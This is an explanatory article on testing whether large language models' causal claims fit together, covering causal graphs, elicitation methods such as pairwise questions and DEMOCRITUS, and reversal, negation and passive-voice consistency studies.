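# Do Language Models Hold Coherent Causal Beliefs? Testing Whether Their Causal Claims Fit Together

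## What causal beliefs are and what it takes for them to be consistent

A causal claim is a statement that one thing brings about another, or that it does not. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make many such claims about medicines, interest rates, car engines and sleep. Anyone can check a single claim against the evidence, where evidence exists, and can also check whether many claims could all be true at once.

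Suppose someone puts three questions to a model in three separate conversations and gets these answers:

- Exercise lowers body weight.
- Body weight raises the risk of type 2 diabetes.
- Exercise has no effect on the risk of type 2 diabetes.

A reader would probably accept any one of these claims at a glance, but together they look inconsistent. If exercise reduces weight, and lower weight reduces the risk of diabetes, then exercise should reduce the risk of diabetes. Working out how strongly the first two claims support that conclusion requires some formal tools.

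### The example as a causal graph

The formal tool used here is a causal graph, which consists of variables and arrows between them. Variables are quantities that can take different values, such as hours of exercise a week, weight in kilograms, or whether a person develops diabetes. An arrow from exercise to weight means that exercise has a direct effect on weight, one that does not pass through any other variable in the graph. Whether an effect is direct therefore depends on which variables the graph includes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains. If appetite is added to the graph, some of the direct effect of exercise on weight may become an indirect effect through appetite.

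Causal graphs usually contain no cycles, meaning that following the arrows never leads back to the start. The introductory guide *Building causal models in pain research* explains that cycles are excluded because a variable cannot cause itself at the same or an earlier time. For example, heavy people may exercise less because of their weight, and exercise in turn affects weight. A graph can show this without a cycle by treating weight at different times as separate variables, so that weight in January affects exercise in February, which affects weight in March.

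Arrows are about interventions. To intervene on exercise is to set its level from outside, overriding whatever normally decides how much people exercise, and to leave everything else running. On the graph this erases the arrows into exercise and keeps the arrows out of it. A randomised trial does roughly this when a coin flip decides who joins the training programme. The total effect of exercise on diabetes is the difference between two averages:

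E[D | do(X = 1)] − E[D | do(X = 0)]

Here D is 1 if a person develops diabetes and 0 if not, X is 1 if the person is in the programme and 0 if not, and "do" means that somebody set X rather than observed it. The total effect includes every route from exercise to diabetes. The direct effect is the effect of exercise on diabetes with the other variables in the graph held fixed.

Setting a variable and observing it can give different results because of confounding, which is correlation that arises from a common cause. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give the example of a job-training course. Motivated people are more likely to enrol and more likely to find work anyway, so enrolment would be correlated with employment even if the course were useless. Studies of exercise and diabetes have the same problem. Boonpor, Parra-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Dose–response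 relationship between device-measured physical activity and incident type 2 diabetes*, followed 40,431 participants in a large British health study who had worn wrist motion sensors. The least active quarter were older and more likely to smoke than the most active quarter. Boonpor and colleagues adjusted for age, smoking and five other likely common causes before comparing the groups.

If a model outputs both that active people get less diabetes and that exercise doesn't prevent it, confounding would explain how both claims could be true. Confounding can't reconcile the three answers above, because they are all about causal effects.

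### Whether the three answers can all be true

The two positive claims together give a path from exercise to diabetes: exercise → weight → diabetes. The three answers are consistent if "no effect" means no direct effect, that is, none apart from any effect through weight.

*Causal Order* (Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with smoking, lung damage and respiratory disease. An expert who hears only about smoking and respiratory disease should draw an arrow between them, but should leave it out once lung damage is on the list. Both answers are right, so we can't tell whether a model has contradicted itself until we know whether the question was about the direct or the total effect. A person who asks whether exercise affects diabetes almost certainly means the total effect, and on that reading the three answers are hard to reconcile.

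They still don't strictly contradict each other. Suppose, as the simplest case, that all effects are linear. Let *a* be the change in weight per hour of exercise, *b* the change in diabetes risk per kilogram, and *c* the direct effect of exercise on the risk. The total effect is *ab* + *c*. Since *a* is negative and *b* is positive, the total is zero only if *c* equals −*ab*, so exercise would have to raise the risk by some other route exactly as much as weight loss lowers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines that in linear models the parameter values producing such coincidences have measure zero, which means, roughly, that values drawn at random would never produce one. Researchers call the assumption that no such coincidence occurs *faithfulness*.

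Published estimates show how large an opposing effect the coincidence would require. According to the meta-analysis *The Effects of Exercise Interventions on Ectopic and Subcutaneous Fat*, exercise training reduced the weight of people with type 2 diabetes by about 2.5 kg compared with controls. The review *Type 2 diabetes mellitus in adults* reports, from one large prevention trial, a 16% lower risk of diabetes for every kilogram lost. The two figures come from different populations, so combining them is only an illustration, but at that rate, losing 2.5 kg would lower the risk by about 35%. To cancel that reduction, exercise would have to raise the risk by about 55% through other routes.

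The claim that exercise has no effect on diabetes is very probably false, whether it refers to the total effect or only to the direct effect, which doesn't run through weight. In the British data, people who did 150 to 300 minutes of moderate activity a week had a 49% lower risk of diabetes than people who did less than 150. Boonpor and colleagues estimated that lower body mass index (weight relative to height) accounted for only 20% of the association with moderate activity and 12% of that with vigorous activity. If those associations are causal, most of the benefit doesn't depend on weight and adds to the benefit of weight loss. The review also describes a trial in which diet and exercise cut the risk among the leaner participants even when they gained weight.

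Answers that seem inconsistent can also all be true if they describe average effects. Wang and colleagues distinguish the effect on an individual from the average effect in a population. If one thing affects a second on average, and the second affects a third on average, the first need not affect the third. For example, exercise might take 4 kg off half the population, whose diabetes risk doesn't depend on weight, and leave the weight of the other half unchanged, whose risk rises with weight. It would then be true that exercise lowers weight by 2 kg on average, that weight raises diabetes risk on average, and that exercise changes nobody's risk. This also requires a coincidence, because nobody who loses weight through exercise can have a risk that depends on weight.

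The chain can also fail for a more ordinary reason, which is that "body weight" is ambiguous. Wang and colleagues cite obesity as a classic example of an ill-defined treatment, one that comes in several versions. Dieting, training, surgery and illness all reduce weight, but they may not have the same effect on diabetes. If "body weight raises the risk" holds for weight lost by dieting but not for weight lost by exercise, the chain breaks without any coincidence. A one-line answer from a model isn't enough to rule this out.

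The three answers conflict if they all concern total effects in the same population, if they use "weight" in the same sense, and if no effects cancel exactly. Jahn and Janzing (2026) generalize this in *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility*. If a chain of effects leads from one variable to another, the claims must include an effect of the first variable on the second. This is one of several conditions for yes-or-no claims to fit a single causal model.

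### Where a model's causal claims come from

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast collection of text. They then train it further on dialogue so that it answers questions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the first stage as learning to simulate many different characters and the second as refining a single character, the Assistant. Neither stage requires the model to have a causal graph, or to make its answer about exercise and diabetes consistent with its answer about exercise and weight.

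The text that language models are trained on contains contradictory causal claims. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, searched the text behind OLMo, a model whose training data are public. They found "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. OLMo answered causal questions more accurately when the correct claim appeared more often in its training text, and its confidence fell as the share of reversed claims grew. Common claims might be easier for some other reason, so Feng and colleagues invented causes and effects with names like "blaonge", inserted them into documents up to 1,000 times each, and trained the model on those documents. Accuracy again rose with the number of mentions.

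Feng and colleagues tested small models, and seeing text in training doesn't help with every causal task. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) had similarly small models sort sentences from medical abstracts by the kind of causal claim they made. The models did no better on sentences from their own training text than on newer ones, and mostly performed at chance. But that task tests whether models can identify what a sentence asserts, while Feng and colleagues asked them what causes what.

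If the strength of each claim depends on how often people wrote it, there is no particular reason for separate claims to be consistent with each other, since different people wrote them. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Causal Curiosity from Prior Causal Belief Networks*, extracted about 15 million cause-and-effect pairs from Reddit and built a "belief network" for each of 15 forums. We wouldn't expect the claims in one forum to be consistent, and a language model learns from something like a great many forums at once.

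A model can also answer the same question differently because it normally picks its words partly at random, or because of what came earlier in the conversation. The effect of earlier conversation is sometimes large. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Views on diabetes are presumably harder to change than views on moral dilemmas. For causal claims about climate, *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) found that judgments were fairly stable between active and passive wording, but much less stable when the question swapped cause and effect.

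Shi and colleagues describe people's causal beliefs as mental models used to explain, predict and intervene. Whether language models have anything of the kind is disputed, but the word "belief" can still refer, more modestly, to a claim that a model keeps making when asked again in a new conversation and in different words. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) similarly uses agreement across contexts to measure how credible an answer is. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes a model from a single running instance of it. Instances of one model probably share most of their beliefs, because training instilled much of what they know, but their reasoning in different conversations can still lead to different answers.

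### Consistent, accurate, or neither

Discussions of the quality of a language model's causal claims tend to confuse four properties. Self-consistency means giving the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded. Global consistency means that all the claims in a set can be true together in one causal model. Accuracy means that the claims match the world. Understanding is harder to define, but it would at least involve using the claims, for instance to work out from exercise → weight → diabetes what a new exercise programme would do, and to notice that "no effect" is inconsistent with that chain.

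A model could be perfectly self-consistent, giving the same three answers about exercise a thousand times, and those answers would still conflict with one another. *CAPE* (2025), a study of how models fill in personality questionnaires, found a similar pattern. Models responded alike to similar items, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others", but struggled to respond in opposite ways to opposed items, such as one about distrusting people and one about trusting what people say.

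Causal beliefs can easily be consistent and wrong. Suppose a model answers that exercise has no effect on weight, weight has no effect on diabetes, and exercise has no effect on diabetes. All three answers are false, but they don't conflict, because the causal graph they describe has no arrows.

The reverse case, a model that is mostly accurate but inconsistent, needs a few more variables. Suppose ten variables form a chain in which each affects the next, and therefore all the later ones, giving 45 pairs with a real effect. A model that gets 44 of them right and denies only the effect of the first variable on the last is 98% accurate, but its claims cannot all be true unless some effects cancel exactly. A model that denies all 45 effects is perfectly consistent but 0% accurate, so the inconsistent model is the better one to rely on.

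Consistency is still worth testing because true claims about the same world are always consistent with each other. If claims conflict, at least one of them is false, but the conflict doesn't show which. Medical studies, not the three answers themselves, show that the answer about exercise and diabetes is the false one.

Passing proves much less, especially with few variables. If the order is fixed, with exercise before weight and weight before diabetes, only one of the eight possible sets of yes-or-no answers is inconsistent: exercise affects weight, weight affects diabetes, but exercise doesn't affect diabetes. Coin flips would therefore pass seven times out of eight. With four variables, 40 of the 64 possible sets of answers pass. The test is hard to pass by chance only when there are many claims.

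### Why mutual fit matters in practice

Jahn and Janzing start from the problem that the accuracy of a causal claim often can't be measured, because the experiments that would settle it are impossible or too expensive. For example, no one can randomly assign literacy rates to countries. Checking whether a set of yes-or-no claims is consistent requires only the claims themselves, and sometimes it is the only check available. Jahn and Janzing warn against reading too much into a good result, which they describe as passing a sanity check.

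Researchers already use language models as a source of causal assumptions. Causal discovery, which means inferring a causal graph from data, needs such assumptions because the data often fit several graphs. For example, X → Y → Z and Z → Y → X can produce the same correlations. Human experts used to supply the assumptions. Vashishtha and colleagues list several methods that use a language model's answers instead, either as a starting guess or as a hard constraint on the result. In the method from *DMCD* (2026), a model drafts the causal hypotheses from descriptions of the variables.

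If such a method takes the three answers about exercise as hard constraints, the graph must contain a route from exercise through weight to diabetes but no route from exercise to diabetes. No graph can satisfy both constraints, so ideally the program stops with an error. If the method treats the answers as soft hints, it may drop one without warning, and an analyst could then estimate that an exercise programme would have zero effect on diabetes.

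## How causal claims are drawn out of a model

The three answers about exercise came from the simplest kind of elicitation, asking about one pair of variables at a time. A researcher could also have asked about exercise, weight and diabetes together, asked for a complete causal graph, or let the model write freely about diabetes and collected the causal claims afterwards. A statement graph has an arrow for every causal claim the model affirmed. Different ways of asking can produce very different statement graphs from the same model, and some make certain contradictions impossible to find.

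### One question per pair

In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 fairly small models with public weights about every ordered pair of variables in six published graphs. The model received a short description of the field, the names of two variables and usually their definitions, then answered yes or no and gave its confidence from 0 to 100. Whether smoking causes bronchitis and whether bronchitis causes smoking are separate questions, so a graph with *n* variables requires *n*(*n* − 1) questions. The six graphs have between 7 and 186 variables and require 41,354 questions in total, or about 2.5 million across the 12 models and five styles of prompt.

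A model asked about each direction separately can claim that two variables cause each other. Jahn and Janzing asked a single question per pair: whether there was an effect and, if so, in which direction. Seven variables therefore needed 21 questions instead of 42. This format rules out a cycle between two variables, but longer cycles can still occur.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, asked people the same kind of question. They gave 20 participants written descriptions of the eight variables in a medical network and asked about the variables two at a time. Some participants were confident about almost everything, while the confidence of others varied from question to question.

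### Three variables at a time

Vashishtha and colleagues had models draw causal arrows between the variables in every group of three. A model that sees exercise, weight and diabetes together can answer, for example, that exercise affects diabetes only through weight. *Scalability of Bayesian Network Structure Elicitation with Large Language Models* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2024) describes this as the most effective of the four prompts that Vashishtha and colleagues proposed.

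A set of *n* variables contains *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 groups of three, and each pair of variables appears in *n* − 2 of them. With 20 variables, the model would give 18 answers about exercise and diabetes, each with a different third variable listed. The researcher has to combine these answers, for example by majority vote. The separate answers are still worth keeping because they show how much the claim depends on which third variable is listed.

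### The whole graph at once

Babakov and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all models from 2023, for entire causal graphs. One copy of the model generated an odd number of expert profiles. Each simulated expert received the full list of variables, discussed what might cause what, and then turned the discussion into a list of arrows. If an expert's graph contained a cycle, the researchers asked the model a further question about the conflicting pair. The final graph kept the arrows that more than half of the experts had drawn.

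The final graph can still contain a cycle after each expert's graph has been repaired. Suppose one expert draws A → B → C, another draws B → C → A, and a third draws C → A → B. None of these graphs contains a cycle, but A → B, B → C and C → A each get two of the three votes, so the majority graph does.

In *Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2024), Jiralerspong and colleagues first ask the model which variables have no causes on the list. They then go through the variables one at a time, asking the model for everything each one affects. Before adding an arrow, the program checks whether it would close a cycle. A later version, *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (2025), also includes the arrows found so far in its prompts and adds only arrows that create no cycle.

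This takes only about *n* + 1 requests, but *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026) points out that the program is committed to each step it takes. The model also lists the affected variables instead of classifying each one, so a variable omitted by mistake looks the same as one the model would have labeled unaffected.

| Procedure | Requests for *n* variables | *n* = 7 | *n* = 20 | *n* = 186 |
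|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each ordered pair, yes or no | *n*(*n* − 1) | 42 | 380 | 34,410 |
| Each pair once, with direction | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 21 | 190 | 17,205 |
| Each group of three | *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 | 35 | 1,140 | 1,055,240 |
| Effects of one variable at a time | *n* + 1 | 8 | 21 | 187 |
| Whole graph, five simulated experts | 10, plus set-up and repairs | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Asking everything ten times, to see which answers are stable, multiplies each figure by ten.

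### Letting the model choose the variables

All these procedures start from a list of variables. Mahadevan (2025), in *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models*, had the model supply the variables too. The system, called DEMOCRITUS, has six modules:

1. Starting from broad topics such as macroeconomics or neuroscience, the model lists subtopics, then subtopics of those, down to a set depth.
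2. For each topic, the model writes three questions beginning "What causes" or "What leads to".
3. For each topic, it also writes three short statements of the form "X causes Y" or "X leads to Y".
4. A program turns the sentences into triples of cause, relation and effect, such as "geopolitical instability", *influences*, "gold accumulation and prices".
5. A neural network places every phrase on a map, close to phrases with related causes and effects.
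6. The system stores the map for each field and can join several fields together.

Only the first three modules use the language model, and they take nearly all the time. A run on economics with 7,004 topics took 16.1 hours on one desktop computer, of which the last three modules took less than a minute. The number of requests depends on the number of topics, not the number of variables, which isn't known in advance. Each topic takes one request for questions and one for statements, so the economics run needed at least 14,000 requests.

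In another run, Mahadevan put 90,016 statements from nine domains through the system and obtained 54,514 concepts and 57,390 relations. Each relation links two concepts, so the average concept appears in about 2.1 relations. The relations cover roughly one in 52,000 of the possible ordered pairs of concepts. Some of them, such as "is-a" and "part-of", aren't causal.

A ratio of about one is not unusual, since the six published graphs that Kumar and colleagues used have between 1.0 and 1.8 arrows per variable. But a missing arrow in a published causal graph is a claim that there is no direct effect, while in DEMOCRITUS it usually means that the subject never came up. The prompts cover only causes, not non-causes, so a claim like "exercise has no effect on diabetes" is unlikely to enter the graph and conflict with other claims.

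A sparse graph in many pieces also has few closed loops of arrows, so it can contain few cycles of three or more variables. The DEMOCRITUS graph for biology has 36,720 phrases and 21,621 arrows. Each arrow can join at most two pieces into one, so the graph has at least 15,099 separate pieces, averaging at most about 2.4 phrases each. The largest piece has 153 phrases and 159 arrows, only seven more than the minimum needed to connect them.

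Differences in wording probably account for much of this. DEMOCRITUS treats every distinct phrase as a new variable, so in Mahadevan's example about gold, "price of gold rises" and "higher gold prices" are separate variables. In one statement from the example, a falling dollar leads to "higher gold prices". If the model also stated that "price of gold rises" leads to a falling dollar, the two claims would form a cycle in meaning but not in the graph.

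Mahadevan describes the results as showing "global causal coherence". The evidence is a map that places related subjects close together, which doesn't show that the claims could all be true together. Mahadevan writes that the network that produces this map "smooths over local inconsistencies". That may improve the map, but a consistency test needs to expose those inconsistencies. Mahadevan also warns that the system can arrange false claims neatly enough to make them look coherent.

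A planned experiment would test whether reversed claims, such as "exercising less improves cardiorespiratory fitness", end up at the edge of the graph when they are added. That result would not reassure me much, because most phrases are already at the edge, connected by a single arrow, and an oddly worded claim would land there whether it was true or false.

### Merging phrases that mean the same thing

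The obvious remedy is to merge phrases with the same meaning. In *From Language to Causality*, Marosi, Váradi and Antal (2025) did this with causal chains they collected from Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes. They converted each phrase into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and merged two phrases if the similarity between their lists exceeded 0.8. A threshold above 0.9 could leave "global warming" and "climate change" separate, while one below 0.7 could merge "greenhouse gases" with "climate change".

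Leaving two names for the same variable unmerged hides contradictions, but merging different variables creates false ones. For example, if "greenhouse gases" and "climate change" become one variable, the true claim that greenhouse gases cause climate change turns into an arrow from a variable to itself. A similarity score may well also treat opposites such as "higher gold prices" and "lower gold prices" as the same thing because they differ by only one word, and then two compatible claims could look like a conflict.

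A fixed list of variables doesn't remove the problem if the names are obscure. Babakov and colleagues asked models to explain the abbreviations in a published graph about barley. The models interpreted five of them, including "nmin" and "ngodn", as the nitrogen content of the soil, so any causal claims they made about those five variables would have been about the same quantity.

Marosi and colleagues also removed some conflicts after merging. When two arrows ran in opposite directions between a pair, they kept the one with the clearly higher certainty score, or marked the pair as ambiguous if the scores were close. The score is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to each piece of the effect's name. Log probabilities are never positive, so a long name tends to score lower than a short one, whatever the model has learned about the causal direction.

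### Sampling documents instead of claims

Kameyama, Kato and colleagues (2026), in *Causality Elicitation from Large Language Models*, have a model write many documents on a topic instead of asking it for causal statements. They extract the events each document mentions and group different descriptions of the same event. Each document becomes a row of ones and zeros showing which events it contains. They then run a causal discovery program, of the kind normally used on data about the world, on this table to produce candidate graphs.

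The number of requests depends on the number of documents. The method also avoids leading questions, since nobody asks the model whether tariffs raise prices. But each arrow in the resulting graph is inferred from which events tend to appear together, rather than stated by the model, and events can appear together because they belong to the same familiar story. Most causal discovery programs also assume that there are no cycles, so the absence of cycles in their graphs isn't evidence that the model's beliefs have none. Kameyama and colleagues present the graphs as hypotheses that a model could plausibly hold, which seems the right way to read them.

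DEMOCRITUS is therefore the better source for a test of contradictions, despite its sparse graphs, because each arrow can be traced to a sentence. A researcher could carefully merge the phrases, then ask the model directly about the pairs that its statements left out.

### How the question changes the answers

The pairwise prompts of Kumar and colleagues show the model only two variables, but the researchers score the answers as claims about direct effects, and whether an effect is direct depends on the full list of variables. The models answered yes for 40.0% of pairs with only an indirect link, compared with 28.2% of the other pairs with no arrow in either direction. Some of the yes answers scored as errors are surely good answers to the question the models received.

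The prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning also leave out the word "directly". Llama 3.3 70B affirmed 16% of the published arrows when it received the variables' definitions, and 84% when the prompt also told it to think step by step. The reasoning may explain most of that increase, but the change in wording makes it hard to be sure.

Jahn and Janzing avoided this ambiguity by asking for total effects, which don't depend on the other variables listed. They defined a yes to mean that intervening on the cause is expected to significantly change the effect. But they also showed the models a table of correlations between all seven variables, so the answers may reflect those data as well as what the models learned in training.

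They also asked about all the pairs in one conversation, where a model can use its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent, or repeat an early mistake. Fresh conversations are a harder test because the model can't see its other answers, so any fit between its claims must come from the model itself. But claims from fresh conversations may conflict only because the model interpreted "weight" differently in each.

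The answers a question permits can matter even more. Kumar and colleagues compared separate yes-or-no questions with a single question that offered three options: A causes B, B causes A, or neither directly. Across four graphs, Llama 3.3 70B affirmed 8% of the published arrows with the yes-or-no questions and 80% with the three-option question. On the largest graph, the three-option question also led it to draw an arrow for 91% of the pairs that should have had none. The yes-or-no questions gave a nearly empty graph, which will pass almost any test for cycles.

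In the three-option format, Llama 3.3 70B and a small Qwen model missed every arrow in the largest graph that ran from the second-named variable to the first. If the variables always appear in the same order, this kind of bias can make a model look free of cycles, because all its arrows point down the list. Shuffling the order within each pair would reveal the bias.

None of these formats lets the model decline to answer. Lin and colleagues imagine a lung specialist who knows a lot about smoking but nothing about the effect of travel, and who leaves the link between travel and tuberculosis blank. If forced to answer yes or no, the specialist would have to make a claim about that link, which might contradict something they do know. One alternative is to keep only the claims that a model makes consistently across prompts. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the arrows that at least four of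 the five prompts supported, the larger models' graphs lost 44.7% of their arrows.

A model's answers can also vary by chance. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Jahn and Janzing used 0.6 and Kumar and colleagues used 1.0. Suppose a model's usual answers about 20 variables are perfectly consistent, but it departs from its usual answer 5% of the time. One pass through the 190 pairs would then contain nine or ten stray answers, enough to produce several contradictions. Jahn and Janzing repeated their yes-or-no questions ten times and averaged the scores, which measures how inconsistent a typical run is. Testing whether the model's usual answers conflict would instead require finding the most common answer to each question before scoring.

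Instructions and programs that prevent cycles affect the results most directly. Before asking about the sizes of effects, Jahn and Janzing had the model put the variables in causal order, and they then asked only about effects that followed that order. Marosi and colleagues steered their models towards tree-like chains to make cycles less likely. Both steps make sense if the goal is a usable graph, but the results can't show whether the models would have avoided cycles unaided.

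### What a report has to state

A finding such as "the model's claims contained no cycles" means little without the exact prompt. Readers need to know whether the prompt asked about direct or total effects, which other variables and data it included, and which answers it allowed. They also need to know the model's version, the temperature, the order of the variables, whether each question had its own conversation, and how the researchers combined repeated answers. Papers can also report basic details inconsistently. Mahadevan's text describes the run of about 90,000 statements as covering nine domains, but a caption gives more than ten. The caption also attributes the statements to GPT models, although the system elsewhere uses Qwen.

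The raw claims matter as much as the finished graph. If a program dropped arrows, merged phrases or sent cycles back for repair, the report should give the number of conflicts before and after these changes, the rule for merging phrases, and a few examples of merged phrases. It should also say what happened to unusable answers. Kumar and colleagues retried them once and excluded any that were still unusable, fewer than 0.2%.

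Finally, a count of contradictions should be compared with the number of pairs or groups of claims that could have conflicted. It also helps to report the number of arrows in the graph and the result for a random graph with the same number. The largest piece of the DEMOCRITUS biology graph has only seven arrows beyond the minimum needed to connect it, so finding no cycles there would be weak evidence of coherence.

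## Contradictory answers about the same cause and effect

The conflict over exercise and diabetes involved three answers, but two answers about the same pair of variables can also conflict. These conflicts are easier to judge because they don't depend on how effects combine along a chain. The usual test is to ask a question, change it in a known way, ask again in a fresh conversation, and compare the answers.

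| Change | First question | Second question | Answers that conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Does exercise lower body weight? | Do people lose weight if they exercise? | One yes, one no |
| Passive voice | Does exercise cause weight loss? | Is weight loss caused by exercise? | One yes, one no |
| Negation | Does exercise affect body weight? | Is it true that exercise has no effect on body weight? | Both yes or both no |
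| Opposite sign | Does exercise lower body weight? | Does exercise raise body weight? | Both yes |
| Reversal | Does exercise affect body weight? | Does body weight affect exercise? | Both yes, if neither can influence the other in turn |

Negation is the strictest of these tests. Exercise either affects weight or doesn't, so a model should accept exactly one of those claims. The opposite-sign test is easy to confuse with it, but a model can consistently answer no to both "Does exercise cause weight gain?" and "Does exercise prevent weight gain?", because exercise might do neither. Two yeses conflict only if both describe the average effect in the same population.

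Even switching to the passive voice can change a claim's meaning slightly. Someone who agrees that asbestos causes lung cancer might hesitate to say that lung cancer "is caused by" asbestos, because most cases come from smoking.

No single test is enough. A model that answers yes to every question passes the first two tests perfectly but fails the other three, and one that always answers no fails only the negation test.

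### A score for each direction

Baldo, Ferreira and Assaad (2026), in *Retrieving Classes of Causal Orders with Inconsistent Knowledge Bases*, turn the rewording test into a number. They ask a model *n* versions of the question whether X causes Y. The consistency score is the share of yes answers:

C(X → Y) = (number of yes answers) / *n*

C(Y → X) is computed separately, from *n* versions of the reverse question. Suppose a model answers yes to nine of ten versions of "Is a sedentary lifestyle a cause of obesity?" and to seven of ten versions of the reverse. The scores are 0.9 and 0.7. They can add up to more than 1 because a model can answer yes in both directions.

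The score's name is a little misleading, since scores of 0 and 1 are equally consistent and 0.5 is the least consistent. Counting conflicting pairs of answers makes this clearer. Ten answers form 45 pairs. With nine yeses and one no, nine pairs (20%) conflict, and with seven yeses and three noes, 21 pairs (47%) conflict. Across the two directions, 63 of the 100 possible pairs of answers are both yes, so someone who asked each question once, in a random wording, would have a 63% chance of seeing the model accept both. Ten wordings are also rather few, since a fair coin would land heads at least seven times in ten flips 17% of the time.

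Baldo and colleagues draw an arrow in the direction with the higher score, here from sedentary lifestyle to obesity, as a step towards putting all the variables in causal order. For a contradiction test, the most interesting fact is that the model usually accepted both directions, and this comparison discards it. Scores of 0.2 and 0.1 would produce the same arrow, even though the model would have mostly denied an effect in either direction.

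Their definition of a "consistent knowledge base" requires that the score for the true direction is never lower than the score for the reverse, so it measures agreement with the true causal graph. A model with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 would meet it, provided the sedentary lifestyle really comes first.

The model under test rewords the questions itself. Baldo and colleagues instruct it to preserve each question's meaning even if it is absurd, presumably because many of the questions reverse cause and effect and a model might correct them. They set the temperature to 0.1, so the answers should vary mostly with the wording rather than by chance. However, their prompt always lists "Yes" as option A and "No" as option B, so a model that tends to choose the first option would get inflated scores in both directions. Swapping the options in half the questions would reveal this.

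### Links that models accept both ways

The largest of these reversal tests is the climate study mentioned earlier, *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues, 2026), first released in October 2025. The study started with 276 pairs of causes and effects, such as CO2 emissions and ocean acidification. Argumentation researchers had collected the pairs from online debates, 95 from Reddit and 181 from X. The debaters included people who accept climate change and people who doubt it.

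Nine models wrote every chain of intermediate steps they could produce for each pair. The researchers split the chains into single links and asked the models a yes-or-no question about each link without showing the rest of the chain. They then asked about each link in reverse and repeated both questions in the passive voice.

| Model | Chains | Links | Links per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2,554 | 10,975 | 4.3 |
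| o1-mini | 1,410 | 5,542 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,744 | 8,506 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 1,359 | 6,438 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,443 | 6,757 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron | 4,430 | 20,991 | 4.7 |
| Mistral Nemo | 1,107 | 5,937 | 5.4 |
| Mixtral | 1,791 | 9,390 | 5.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1,257 | 12,819 | 10.2 |

Allein and colleagues report totals of 16,230 chains and 83,688 links, which exclude o1's chains for the Reddit pairs. Their counts by model add up to 17,095 chains and 87,355 links.

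The models reaffirmed most of their own links, with little difference between the reasoning models (o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek R1) and the others. They also accepted about half of the reversed links. Allein and colleagues report these as overall patterns, without a rate for each model. The models contributed very different numbers of links, and Nemotron and Phi-4-mini together supplied 39% of them, so these two could dominate any pooled rate.

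The closest thing to results by model is a comparison of whole chains for the pairs from X. The models judged their own chains and one another's, and a chain passed only if the judge approved every link. Chains from the reasoning models and GPT-4o tended to pass more often. Longer chains are less likely to pass under this rule. If a model independently approves each link with 90% probability, a five-link chain passes 59% of the time. If it correctly rejects each reversed link half the time, it rejects all five only 3% of the time. One chain from Phi-4-mini had 523 links and therefore essentially no chance of passing.

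Allein and colleagues measured the effect of the passive voice in two ways. The first measure is the share of links for which a model's active and passive answers differed. The second is the share of links accepted in only one form, out of those the model accepted in at least one. Both measures lay between 0.09 and 0.24 for the original links and between 0.25 and 0.51 for the reversed links.

The low figures for the original links are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem. A model that said yes to a random 90% of the questions in each form would give different active and passive answers for 18% of links, well inside the observed range. A model that said yes at random to half of the reversed links would disagree with itself on 50% of them by the first measure and 67% by the second, so the models mostly did better than chance on reversed links. A fair comparison between the two kinds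 of link would need a statistic that corrects for how often the model says yes.

Allein and colleagues attribute the instability on reversed links to position heuristics, meaning that models rely on which event the question names first. The supposed cause comes first in the active question "Does A cause B?" and second in the passive "Is B caused by A?" But a model that relied only on position would change its answer just as often for the original links, and the models didn't. The models may have been less sure about the reversed claims, many of which are debatable.

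The models could also have accepted reversed links because they tend to answer yes. The smaller models that Kumar and colleagues tested answered yes for more than a quarter of unlinked pairs. Asking about randomly matched events from the same chains would show how much of the 50% comes from this tendency.

All nine models date from early 2025 or before, so the results describe an earlier generation of models. Each model answered each question only once, so the results also include some random variation.

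### How many reversals are true

Accepting a claim and its reverse is a mistake only if the reverse is false. Climate is an awkward subject for this test because many of its processes involve feedback. Warming melts ice, which makes the Earth's surface less reflective, so the surface absorbs more sunlight and warms further. A model that accepts both "warming causes ice to melt" and "melting ice causes warming" is therefore correct.

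In other reversals, both directions are true only because a phrase is vague. Allein and colleagues give the example of pollution and harm to trees. Air pollution damages trees, and the loss of trees leads to soil erosion, which washes sediment and pollutants into rivers. Both claims are reasonable, but the first concerns air pollution and the second water pollution. If the variables were more precise, the two arrows would connect different pairs and there would be no reversal.

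The 50% acceptance rate limits the possible number of errors, but the limits depend on how many of the reversed links are true, which can't be determined from the rate alone. If none were true, half of the models' answers would be wrong. If a fifth were true, at least 30% would be wrong. If half were true, anywhere from none to all of the answers could be wrong.

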